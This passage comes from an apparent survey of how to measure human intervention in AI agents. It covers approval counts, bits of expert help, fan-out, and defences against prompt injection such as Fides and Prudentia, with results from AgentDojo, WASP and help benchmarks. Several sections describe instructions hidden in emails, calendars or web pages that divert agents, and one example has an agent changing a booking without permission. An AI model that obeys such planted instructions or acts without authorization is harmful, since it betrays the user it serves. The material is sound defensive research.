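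Knowing the setting is also not enough to predict how often an agent will stop. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click, and they leave the question open. On a task with thirty clicks, the first agent could stop once and the second 30 times. They also gave different grades for human involvement to two systems they describe similarly. They describe both Dream Team, a software development application, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from data, as having one agent that requires a human while the others work without one, but Dream Team received the higher grade.

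Even a precise rule in the code doesn't determine the number of interventions, because the model chooses which steps to take. Agents X and Y needed different numbers of approvals to forward the same three emails, but if they used the same program with different models, a code inspector would give them the same grade. The "always" setting doesn't guarantee an intervention either, because the developer can configure an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. An inspector can tell which pauses the program allows or requires, but somebody has to run the agent to find out how many occur.

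### How much the helper told the agent

A person who picks the right move for an agent at every step gives it far more information than one who clicks "allow". In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues measured such help in bits. To estimate how likely a model was to complete hard tasks that it almost never completed alone, they had an expert guide it and measured how much guidance the expert gave. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests this method, called "expert best-of-N".

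At each step, the evaluator samples N possible continuations from the model and ranks them from most to least probable. The expert picks the first one on the list that she believes will make progress. If it is number i on the list, the choice costs

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

Picking the first continuation counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.6, the third as 3.6 and the tenth as 6.8, on the assumption that an expert who has to go further down the list is supplying more of the solution. The bits add up to the total help, and each one halves the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone. If the expert picks the first, third and second continuations in a three-step task, the total is 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 ≈ 7.2 bits, and the estimated chance is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%.

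The fractions in the formula (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to exactly 1, because the i-th fraction equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and everything after the first term cancels. The method therefore treats the expert's choice as a random draw in which the first item on the list comes up half the time, the second a sixth of the time, and so on. These probabilities are the same at every step, for every model and task.

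Measuring interventions in bits can distinguish ones that a count treats as identical. Under the usual definition of information, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If a user approves 99 requests out of 100, each approval carries about 0.01 bits and the one refusal carries 6.6. A count records 100 interventions, even though the agent could have predicted nearly all of them.

Expert best-of-N can measure only help that the model could have produced itself, since the expert has to find it among the model's own samples. The password in the bill run would almost never appear in those samples. The expert also can't tell from them whether the user wants to pay the November bill or the December one. The method also takes a lot of expert time, because an expert may have to read several continuations at every step.

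Højmark and colleagues argue that the conversion from bits to a chance of success is wrong. If almost any continuation would do at a step and the expert picks the first, the estimate should hardly change, because the model would nearly always have got past that step alone, but the formula halves it. After ten such steps, the total is 10 bits and the estimated chance of success is 1/1,024, even though the model would almost always have succeeded.

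They then tried the method on multi-step tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They mainly used GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo on easier tasks, so the specific success rates are now out of date. The estimates were consistently lower than the true rates and showed little correlation with them. Underestimating is risky when the task is dangerous, because it makes a model seem safer than it is.

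The objection also counts against bits as a measure of help. Every step adds at least one bit even if the expert changes nothing, so long tasks accumulate bits just because they have more steps. Totals are easier to compare between two agents that take the same number of steps.

Some help adds no bits because nobody chooses a continuation for the agent. For example, Phuong and colleagues' other technique, the milestone method, splits a task into stages and starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already completed, using a human-written solution. This gives the agent substantial help. Højmark and colleagues found that this method often gave estimates that were too low as well, partly because agents can reach the right answer by routes the milestones don't include.

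The model of multi-step tasks in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) can be used to calculate how much it helps an agent to keep its progress after a failure. For example, a task might have four milestones and allow twenty attempts in all, each with a 1% chance of passing the next milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about 1.7 in 10 million. If it keeps its progress, for example because a person restores its last saved state, the chance is about 4 in 100,000, some 250 times higher, even though that person hasn't told the agent anything about how to do the task.

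Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure also affects what an evaluator can conclude from failed attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten of its attempts at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, an evaluator can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same claim holds for only 10 attempts. Both claims assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test.

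### How long an agent can be left alone

In robotics, according to Feng, McDonald and Zhang, researchers broadly understand autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period. Olsen and Goodrich, who worked on human-robot interaction, used two measures of this kind. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. If a robot alternates between working alone and receiving attention, then

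fan-out = (neglect tolerance + attention time) / attention time.

The same arithmetic works for software agents. If an agent can work for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's time, its fan-out is 15/3 = 5, because the person can help four other agents while the first one works.

Fan-out accounts for the length of each interruption, which a count omits. Two agents that each stop every 15 minutes both need four interventions an hour. If one needs a 15-second click each time, its fan-out is 15/0.25 = 60. If the other needs a 5-minute discussion, its fan-out is 15/5 = 3.

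These are best-case figures because they assume that no two agents need help at the same time. With five agents that each need attention a fifth of the time, the person is busy every minute. If the agents' needs arose independently, two or more would need her at once about 26% of the time, and all but one would have to wait. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to remember what each agent was doing.

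Another difficulty in applying neglect tolerance to agents is that someone has to notice when performance has dropped. A robot stuck against a wall is easy to spot, but an agent that has paid a bill from the wrong account may keep working with no sign of trouble. An evaluator who missed the error would record a long neglect tolerance. If an agent stops at every payment, how long it works alone may depend on when the next payment comes up and have little to do with how well it is working.

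Fan-out can also penalize speed. Suppose the agent above needs one 3-minute intervention per task, and a new version does its own share of the work in 6 minutes instead of 12. Its fan-out falls from 5 to 9/3 = 3, although it needs no more help than before and finishes each task sooner. One person completes 20 tasks an hour with either five slow agents or three fast ones, because each task takes 3 minutes of that person's time either way. To find out how much work one person can supervise, an evaluator needs to multiply the number of interventions per task by their average length, and fan-out alone doesn't provide either figure.

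## Benchmark tests that assume a person would approve

Kolluri and colleagues applied HITL load and TCR@k to four agent designs on the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks. No live user took part, so the results show how often each design would interrupt a user who approves everything, and how many tasks the design would complete.

### Four designs

The simplest design, Basic, has no labels and asks for approval before every consequential action. Basic-IFC adds labels and asks only when a call fails the policy check. Fides, which Costa and colleagues designed, also hides untrusted data from the model. Prudentia extends Fides by giving the model the policies, requiring it to plan before it reads untrusted data, and letting it ask the user to endorse that data.

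The three designs with labels follow two policies. The "trusted action" policy held up the payment of the emailed bill because the decision to pay came from untrusted data. It also requires trusted values for arguments that matter for safety, such as the recipient of a payment. The "permitted flow" policy applies to tools that send data out, and allows a message if every recipient already has permission to read its contents. If Ann, Bob and Carol can read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan can read another, a text that draws on both can go only to Bob and Carol.

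A tool that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two policies. An agent can therefore email a confidential file to an outsider if the user's own request led it to. It can also email people after reading a stranger's email, if they already have access to what it sends.

When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores the data in a sealed variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the program fills in the contents. The agent can forward three emails this way, but it can't summarise them unless a model reads them. Fides has a "quarantined" model do this in isolation, without access to tools. The summary goes into a new sealed variable, and the main model sends it without reading it. An instruction hidden in one of the emails could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the agent call another tool.

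This doesn't work for tasks that Kolluri and colleagues call data-dependent, such as carrying out a to-do list in an email, because the main model has to read the list to know which tools to call. Fides can open the variable, but every later call that needs a trusted context then requires approval. Costa and colleagues describe a partial workaround in which the quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about the hidden data. The policy accepts the answer because an attacker can influence only one bit. This saves the user an approval, but an attacker may control the answer.

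The table gives the number of interventions for four tasks, assuming each agent finds the best plan its design allows and the colleague doesn't already have access to the emails.

| Task | Basic | Basic-IFC | Fides | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send 50 to my sister at this account | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward three emails to a colleague in one message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Send a colleague a summary of three emails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
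| Work through a ten-item to-do list in an email | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Fides doesn't always find the best plan. Its model isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then need approval to forward the emails. Prudentia's tool descriptions state which tools require a trusted context. Before opening a variable, the agent must call a planning tool and state why the quarantined model can't do the task, what the agent expects to find, and which protected calls will follow.

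### One endorsement or ten approvals

When Prudentia opens the variable, it also has to choose whether to request an endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues instruct it to ask if it expects to make more than one protected call afterwards, and otherwise to open the variable without asking.

This rule minimizes the count if the agent's forecast is right. With exactly one call to come, both options require one intervention, and the approval is the more informative request because the user sees the actual payment or message. But the agent has to decide before it reads the email. Asking for an unnecessary endorsement adds one intervention, while skipping the endorsement and then finding ten items leads to ten approvals instead of one endorsement. An agent minimizing the expected count would therefore ask for an endorsement whenever it saw more than a 10% chance of a ten-item list, even if the email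 would otherwise contain nothing to act on.

Kolluri and colleagues include a run in which the agent, Prudentia, rightly skips the endorsement. The user asks how many appointments she has on a certain day and requests a password reset link. Prudentia notes that it won't need any protected tools, opens the calendar entries and the email, and answers with no interventions. But the policies don't check what an agent tells its user, so an attacker who planted an instruction in the calendar might get the agent to pass on a false link while the intervention count stayed at zero.

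The published loads presumably count each endorsement as one intervention, since the researchers call the endorsement of the ten-item list "a single HITL interaction". If they had left endorsements out, an endorsed to-do list would have scored zero, and Prudentia's load would have been too low on the tasks for which they added the option.

They considered a similar option for secrecy, in which the user would declare a piece of private data fit to share. They left it out and preferred to ask about each message, because whether something is appropriate to share depends heavily on the situation.

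### A user who never refuses

AgentDojo has four groups of tasks, which simulate banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. Kolluri and colleagues don't report the number of tasks, but nearly all their figures for average turns per task fit groups of 16, 21, 20 and 40 tasks, each attempted five times, which confirms the total of 97. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 in each of the four designs, with no attacker present.

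It is reasonable to assume approval in successful runs with no attacker, and doing so makes the test practical. Based on the published loads, a live user would have had to answer roughly 2,600 prompts in the successful runs alone. Two live users might also give different answers, which would make the designs harder to compare.

The AgentDojo comparison assumes security rather than testing it. Kolluri and colleagues say that no attack succeeds in this setting, partly because they assume that a person would review and stop any harmful call. A simulated approver can't show whether people reliably do that.

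The assumption particularly favors endorsement. A user who approves a payment has to check the amount and recipient. A user who endorses an email has to judge the whole text, and any instruction she overlooks is then treated as trusted in every later call. None of the emails in these runs contained such an instruction, so the test measured how many clicks endorsements save but not the harm a mistaken endorsement would do.

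### Results on AgentDojo

The table gives the main results. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Design | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@3 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 48.2 ± 3.0 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 62.5% |
| | Basic-IFC | 32.4 ± 3.3 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| | Fides | 18.8 ± 1.9 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| | Prudentia | 16.4 ± 3.5 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
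| o4-mini | Basic | 48.6 ± 5.0 | 32.8% | 62.9% | 68.5% | 70.1% |
| | Basic-IFC | 34.6 ± 3.8 | 42.5% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| | Fides | 36.8 ± 4.6 | 53.2% | 68.5% | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| | Prudentia | 19.2 ± 6.5 | 59.4% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 52.0 ± 14.3 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| | Basic-IFC | 40.4 ± 13.3 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| | Fides | 41.3 ± 3.2 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 75.1% | 78.9% |
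| | Prudentia | 7.3 ± 2.5 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 59.4 ± 2.7 | 28.0% | 63.1% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| | Basic-IFC | 39.4 ± 3.0 | 38.4% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| | Fides | 7.8 ± 2.0 | 50.3% | 54.6% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| | Prudentia | 23.8 ± 9.8 | 42.5% | 58.4% | 61.2% | 61.4% |

On o3-mini, each addition to the design lowers the load and raises the share of tasks the agent completes alone. TCR@0 rises by 34.8 percentage points from Basic to Prudentia. Labels account for 11.2 of those points, sealed variables for 14.6, and Prudentia's planning and endorsements for the other 9.0. The load falls by 31.8 interventions, half of which comes from labels.

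The comparison between Basic and Basic-IFC is the cleanest in the study. On every model, the two have the same completion rates and the same variation in those rates between runs. The researchers appear to have scored a single set of runs under two rules for when to ask. If so, the difference in load comes entirely from the rule.

These two rows also give the quantity in the paper's abstract, the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without approval. Basic asks before every consequential action, so its load equals the number of such actions in its successful runs. The labels made approval unnecessary for 33% of these actions on o3-mini, 34% on GPT-4o, 29% on o4-mini and 22% on GPT-5. Even on GPT-4o, the most favorable model, a user of Basic-IFC would have to approve about two-thirds of the agent's consequential actions.

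Prudentia does best on GPT-5, where it completes 72.7% of the tasks without help. On the same model, Fides completes 57.1% without help and has more than five times the load. The TCR@k figures imply that about 15 of Fides's successes needed exactly one intervention and about six needed more, with those six accounting for roughly 26 of its 41 interventions. Almost none of Prudentia's successes needed more than one intervention. Endorsements replacing strings of approvals would produce this pattern, but better planning could too.

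On tasks that don't require the main model to read untrusted data, Prudentia's TCR@0 is up to 25% higher than Fides's, a gain that Kolluri and colleagues attribute to opening fewer variables. On data-dependent tasks, its load is up to 2.5 times lower, which they attribute to the choice between endorsement and approval.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them by removing one feature at a time. Prudentia's instructions also differ from those of Fides in other ways. For example, they tell the agent to keep working until it has completely resolved the request, which could raise the completion rate even without labels or endorsements. They also define what counts as an intervention and tell the agent to minimize the number. Fides receives no such instruction, which may explain part of Prudentia's lead.

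### Where the ranking changes

Kolluri and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, labels reduce interventions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 at the same completion rate. That range comes from o3-mini. The reductions are smaller on o4-mini, at 1.4 for Basic-IFC and 1.3 for Fides, and on GPT-5, at about 1.3 for both. They also report that Prudentia consistently has a lower load than the other designs, by up to 2.9 times compared with Basic and 1.9 times compared with Fides, and completes at least as many tasks. These figures cover o3-mini and o4-mini, the two models in the main text. The GPT-5 results in the appendix show much larger reductions for Prudentia, of about 7 and 5.7 times, but the GPT-4o results contradict the finding.

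On GPT-4o, Fides has by far the lowest load of the four designs (7.8, against 23.8 for Prudentia). It also completes the most tasks alone, but it has the lowest TCR@k from k = 1 onward. The average of TCR@0 to TCR@3, which counts failures against a design, is 62.0% for Basic-IFC, 57.1% for Basic, 55.6% for Prudentia and 54.3% for Fides.

The likely reason is that GPT-4o has trouble working with data it can't see. Kolluri and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, handle sealed variables and quarantined queries better. The three reasoning models all complete more tasks with Fides than with Basic, while GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, completes far fewer. Whether hiding data helps an agent therefore depends on the model, and a test on GPT-4o alone would have made Basic-IFC look like the best choice for most users.

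The load penalizes an agent for finishing harder tasks, as the results for Fides on different models show. Its load rises from 7.8 on GPT-4o to 18.8 on o3-mini, 36.8 on o4-mini and 41.3 on GPT-5. Its completion rate rises in the same order, from 56.3% to 78.9%. Judged by load alone, Fides is least autonomous on GPT-5, even though it completes the most tasks without help on that model.

On o4-mini, the curves of Fides and Prudentia cross. Prudentia leads by 6.2 points with no interventions, but by only half a point at k = 2. At k = 3 Fides leads, 73.6% to 72.4%, and its final completion rate is also higher, 75.7% to 73.2%. For a user willing to answer three prompts per task, Prudentia's only clear advantage is that it would interrupt her about half as often overall.

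### How steady the figures are

Some of these differences are too small to support a conclusion. On o3-mini, the loads of Fides and Prudentia differ by 2.4 interventions, which is less than the standard deviation of Prudentia's load. The 9-point difference in TCR@0 on the same model is much more reliable, since it is about four times its standard error if there were five independent runs of each design. The halving of the load on o4-mini is also reliable. Fides's lead at k = 3 on that model is only 1.2 points, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 4.9, so the crossing may be due to chance.

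GPT-5's load looks especially variable in the Basic design, with a standard deviation of 14.3 around a load of 52.0. The load in Basic-IFC is 11.6 lower and varies almost as much, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. But if both figures come from the same runs, Basic-IFC can never have the higher load, because it requests approval for only a subset of the same actions.

Two of the sixteen printed loads, 41.3 for Fides and 7.3 for Prudentia, both on GPT-5, can't be averages over five runs. Each run has a whole number of interventions, so an average over five runs must be a multiple of 0.2, as the other fourteen loads are. Both figures could be averages over three runs. The researchers might have calculated Prudentia's curve and its load on GPT-5 from different sets of runs, which may also explain why the two don't match. The mismatch doesn't change the main result, because the load of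 8.5 that the curve implies would still be about a fifth of Fides's, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact ratio.

The standard deviations cover only the models' randomness on the same 97 tasks, not how much the results would change with different tasks. That change could be large when about six to-do lists or similar jobs produce most of a design's load. Endorsements would do little for an office worker who never gets instructions by email, but they could help more than they do in the benchmark if her colleagues send her lists all day.

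### What fewer interruptions cost

Prudentia needs more computation than the other designs because its long instructions, planning steps and quarantined queries add to the text the model has to process. On the banking tasks with o3-mini, the average input was about 490 tokens (words or parts of words) for Basic-IFC, 3,500 for Fides and 17,400 for Prudentia. Most of Prudentia's input repeats from one model call to the next, so the provider can store it and charge less for it. Kolluri and colleagues estimated these figures from their logs and describe them as rough.

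They give costs in money only for GPT-4o.

| Average cost per task, in US cents | Banking | Slack | Travel | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic-IFC | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fides | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Prudentia | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

One pass through all 97 tasks would cost about $0.80 with Basic-IFC and $4.43 with Prudentia. For the extra $3.64, Prudentia needs 15.6 fewer interventions, which works out to about 23 cents for each one avoided. That would be cheap if an approval takes a person even a minute, but the figure is too low. Prudentia completes fewer tasks than Basic-IFC on GPT-4o, so some of the missing interventions belong to tasks it didn't finish.

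The user may also have to wait longer. On o3-mini, the average task took 3.2 turns (calls to the model) with Basic-IFC, 4.5 with Fides and 6.8 with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues didn't record the time but say that it closely follows the number of turns. They hadn't tried to reduce the overhead, and they suggest running the planning step alongside other calls or training the model to need shorter instructions. Twice as many turns may not matter to a user who has left her desk, but if she is watching the screen, the delay offsets part of what she gains from fewer prompts.

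### Two simple tasks on a hostile website

WASP tests agents that operate a web browser and, unlike the AgentDojo runs, includes attackers. Its 84 cases use only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. They also use 21 attacker goals, 12 on a simulated copy of the programming site GitLab and 9 on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. Each goal appears in two forms, as instructions on the page or as a link for the agent to follow, and each form is paired with both user tasks. That makes 48 cases for GitLab and 36 for Reddit.

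Kolluri and colleagues labelled all content written by site users as untrusted and replaced it with sealed variables. Buttons and other parts of the site itself stayed visible and trusted. Clicking, typing and moving between pages required a trusted context, while scrolling and hovering didn't.

Prudentia had a load of zero with every model on both sites, and no attack succeeded against it. Basic's results varied widely.

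| Model and site | Attacks that diverted Basic | Average load, Basic | Completed, Basic | Completed, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GitLab | 20.8% | 2.87 | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, Reddit | 47.2% | 1.56 | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| o1, GitLab | 29.2% | 3.08 | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| o1, Reddit | 36.1% | 1.67 | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini, GitLab | 14.6% | 3.65 | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| o3-mini, Reddit | 61.1% | 1.08 | 25.0% | 58.3% |
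| o4-mini, GitLab | 25.0% | 3.06 | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| o4-mini, Reddit | 52.8% | 1.00 | 36.1% | 63.9% |

The zero load is expected from these tasks. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so Prudentia can leave all the untrusted text sealed, and every click then passes the check. Kolluri and colleagues make the same point, and they left Fides out of the WASP results because it would perform about as well. The test is therefore evidence for sealed variables, but it provides little evidence about Prudentia's planning and none about endorsements. A request to upvote whichever post gives the best advice would be a harder test, because something would have to read the posts and the next click would depend on the answer.

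Basic needs approval for each click, so its load isn't zero. Its averages appear to be total interventions divided by all the cases on a site, including those it failed. On o3-mini, the average of 1.08 for Reddit fits 39 interventions over 36 cases, and 3.65 for GitLab fits 175 over 48. If only successful runs contributed interventions, as the definition requires, Basic needed a similar number per completed case on both sites, 4.3 on Reddit and 5.0 on GitLab. The averages in the table make Reddit look far less demanding mainly because Basic failed three-quarters of the cases there.

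In the AgentDojo runs, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would stop harmful calls, but their attack figures for WASP assume that nobody refuses anything. On WASP, they report that attacks diverted Basic in up to 61.1% of cases, even though Basic is supposed to ask before every click. They count an attack as successful once it diverts the agent, whether or not the attacker reaches the goal, so an attentive user could have refused the next step in many of these cases. The load is how often Basic would have asked. A user who read each request carefully would presumably suffer fewer successful attacks than the table suggests, but the prompts would not protect a user who clicked "allow" every time.

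### Other counts of approvals

GPT-5, the newest model tested, came out in August 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it. The load on a user of Basic stayed between 48 and 60 with all four models, which suggests that better models won't reduce it much. Prudentia's load was lowest with the strongest model, so a newer model might reduce it further, but four models from one company aren't enough to establish a trend.

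Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, take up the same problem with a different approach to permission. When a call fails its check, their program searches a set of registered remedies for one that would make the call acceptable. For example, the agent can open a temporary copy of the conversation, read the untrusted email there and bring back only one of a fixed set of answers. The main conversation stays trusted, and nobody has to click anything. (A hidden instruction could still make the copy return the wrong answer from the set.)

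If the call needs permission, the permission covers that exact call and changes no labels, so unlike an endorsement, it can't free later actions. If ten payments based on an email each failed the check, they would need ten permissions. A person, a fixed rule or a second model can have the authority to grant these, so an evaluator who wanted a HITL load for this system would have to know who or what held that authority in each case. Kravchenko and colleagues mainly report task completion and security. In 6,600 test runs, their system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and they observed no successful attack in the 1,320 runs that tested its protection.

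A count of approvals also depends on how much each one covers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes that the user approve a description of the whole task, after which a program checks that every call is consistent with it. In its benchmark, 44 tasks involve at least three tool calls, and 26 of those involve at least five. Approving every call in these tasks would take at least 184 clicks, compared with 44 for approving each task once. This comparison assumes that the user confirms every call, including those that only look something up, so it favors whole-task approval more than a comparison with Basic would. In one of the paper's examples, a user who asks to pay a quarter of her bank balance would first have to confirm the balance.

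Products also differ in how much one approval covers. Wang and colleagues found systems that ask once for each call, each batch of related actions, each plan or each session. Claude Code has an "always allow" option, and Copilot's command-line tool can grant permissions for a whole session. With such an option, the ten-item to-do list might need ten clicks the first time and none the next day. Basic has no such option in Kolluri and colleagues' tests, so its load probably overstates how often a product with lasting permissions would interrupt its user.

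Lasting permissions reduce the count by giving the agent more freedom, and that can defeat the purpose of asking. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open problem how to reduce repeated requests without letting the agent do more than the user authorized. It suggests that a new call shouldn't need a new approval if it falls within a decision the user has already made. To apply that to the to-do list, a program would have to determine whether "do what's on the list" covers a payment the user didn't know was on it.

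## Experiments in which a helper changes the outcome

In the AgentDojo tests, the imaginary user approved everything, so her answers never changed what the agent did next. In other experiments, the helper supplies facts, corrects drafts or takes over whole steps, and the agent may finish a task it would otherwise have failed. Researchers have to measure this kind of help by running the same tasks with different amounts or kinds of it and comparing the results, because they can't measure it by counting interventions afterwards.

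### Tasks rescued and tasks lost

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, ran agents on 397 tasks, both alone and with a helper. The tasks cover customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, as well as programming, research proposals and bargaining. The helper was GPT-4.1 playing the user. It could give three kinds of help:

- clarification, which supplies missing information,
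- feedback, which comments on a plan or draft,
- control, which approves, blocks or takes over an action.

When the agent requests any of these, it stops until the user replies. Each field had a limit on the number of rounds, but the researchers didn't vary it.

In one task, a traveller wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. The agent working alone kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. With a user available, it asked about the cabin, showed the user the flights it had found, got permission and booked the right ones.

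The benchmark has five levels of human participation, A1 to A5, and Wu and colleagues tested three of them. At A1, the agent can't contact anyone. At A3, it can request all three kinds of help, and the user usually speaks only when asked. At A4, the user also volunteers some relevant information at a fixed point in the run.

The "rescue rate" is the share of tasks an agent fails at A1 that it then completes at A3. For GPT-4.1, it averages 28.1% across the six fields and reaches 65.4% on research proposals. For the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it averages 0.5%. All five models in the study are now well behind the best ones, so the completion rates are out of date.

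The rescue rate leaves out tasks that an agent completes alone but fails with help. These losses can be calculated from the published percentages, which convert to whole numbers of tasks. The table shows this calculation for GPT-4.1.

| Field | Tasks | Completed alone | Completed with help | Rescued | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
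| Programming | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 | 9 |
| Research proposals | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Shops | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Phone companies | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 397 | 90 | 141 | 73 | 22 |

On the airline tasks, the agent with help completed two tasks it had failed alone and failed four it had completed alone. Help therefore made the results worse, yet the rescue rate is 7.7%. Across all fields, the agent with help failed nearly a quarter of the tasks it had completed alone. Each task ran only once per setting, so some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance. Even an agent that ignored its helper would show some rescues if its results varied from run to run.

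Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with human helpers in *UpBench*. They used 322 simple, well-defined jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, marked the agent's work against them and commented on each criterion. If the work failed, the agent could revise it using the comments. An intervention was therefore a full round of comments, and most agents got no more than one.

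| Model | Completed alone | Completed after comments | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Yi and colleagues didn't test how the agents performed when they retried without comments, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from having a second chance. The comments also identified the criteria the agent had failed, and the second mark was based on the same criteria. Most users can't offer help that specific, because they don't have a marking scheme.

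The two studies also calculate the rescue rate differently. Yi and colleagues divide by the failed jobs that got a second attempt, not by all failed jobs. Their figures imply that Claude failed 194 jobs, retried about 159 and rescued 37, or 23% of the retries and 19% of the failures. Claude has the highest rescue rate in the table but the smallest gain in completion, because it had fewer failures to rescue.

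A rescue rate also depends on how much information the agent lacks when it works alone. Wu and colleagues chose and adapted their tasks so that the user could contribute. In the customer service tasks, only the user knows certain key facts, so an agent that fails without the user isn't necessarily weak. They therefore compared all three levels of participation only on programming and research proposals, where the agent has the full assignment from the start.

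### Where more help did not raise completion

In those two fields, GPT-4.1's completion rate rose with each level. In programming, it went from 39.1% at A1 to 52.2% at A3 and 63.5% at A4. In research proposals, it went from 13.3% to 66.7% and then 70.0%.

The last step on research proposals was a poor return on the extra help. The share of steps taken by the human (HIR) doubled from 7% to 14%, but the agent completed only one more task overall, gaining eight and losing seven. On programming it gained 19 and lost six. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to information that came too early, repeated what the agent already had or distracted it. (Elsewhere they give HIRs of 20% and 32% for GPT-4.1 at A3 on these two fields, where this comparison has 7% and 22%, so the figures are hard to compare with those of other studies.)

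Adding more kinds of help could also make the results worse. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 three kinds of help, first separately and then together. The table shows the share of previously failed tasks that the model completed, grouped by what the task required from the user.

| What the task required | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only the user knew | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
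| Requirements the user hadn't stated | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Input from several people | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Adapting to a change of goal | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

In four of the five groups, the best single kind of help did better than all three together. Some of these gaps are only a few tasks, but it's plausible that an agent with more options sometimes asks for the wrong thing or asks too often. Giving every intervention the same weight can also be misleading. In the table, feedback rescued more than twice as many of the tasks that needed repeated checking as clarification did.

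For tasks with actions that needed the user's authorization, Wu and colleagues instead measured how often the agent avoided acting without it. The rate was 100% with control alone, 97% with all three kinds of help, and just over 50% with only clarification or only feedback. Some of this difference comes from the test's design, because an agent that cannot request authorization can pass only by not taking the action.

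Help made little difference when the agent couldn't use it. In programming, the helper took 41.4% of the steps in Llama-3.1-8B's runs, yet the model completed 1.7% of the tasks both with and without help. Claude Sonnet 4 had an HIR of 93.7% on the bargaining tasks and completed none of them. It also completed none of the research proposals, but its HIR there was only 10.9% because it usually submitted a proposal after consulting the user very little. A low HIR can therefore mean that an agent needs little help or that it fails to detect that it needs help.

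The timing of help also matters, as Feng, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 with ReHAC, their system for deciding whether the agent or the helper takes each step. In the runs below, GPT-3.5 was the agent and GPT-4 was the helper, and each step the helper took counted as one intervention. The number of interventions was not capped, but training subtracted 8 points from the task score, out of 100, for each one. HotpotQA is the set of Wikipedia questions, and InterCode is the set of database queries.

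| Who decides when the helper acts | HotpotQA: HIR | HotpotQA: score | InterCode: HIR | InterCode: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (agent alone) | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 53.0 |
| Chance | 50.8% | 42.7 | 50.1% | 66.0 |
| A model prompted to choose | 34.1% | 40.5 | 9.9% | 59.3 |
| ReHAC | 51.5% | 46.9 | 4.2% | 62.0 |
| Nobody (helper alone) | 100% | 54.8 | 100% | 73.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReHAC and random choice gave the helper about the same share of the steps, but ReHAC scored 4.2 points higher. On InterCode, ReHAC scored higher than the prompted model, and its HIR was less than half the prompted model's. Judging by the penalties, the helper took about one step for every four InterCode tasks under ReHAC, compared with nearly three steps per task under random choice. Each test had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences in score are uncertain.

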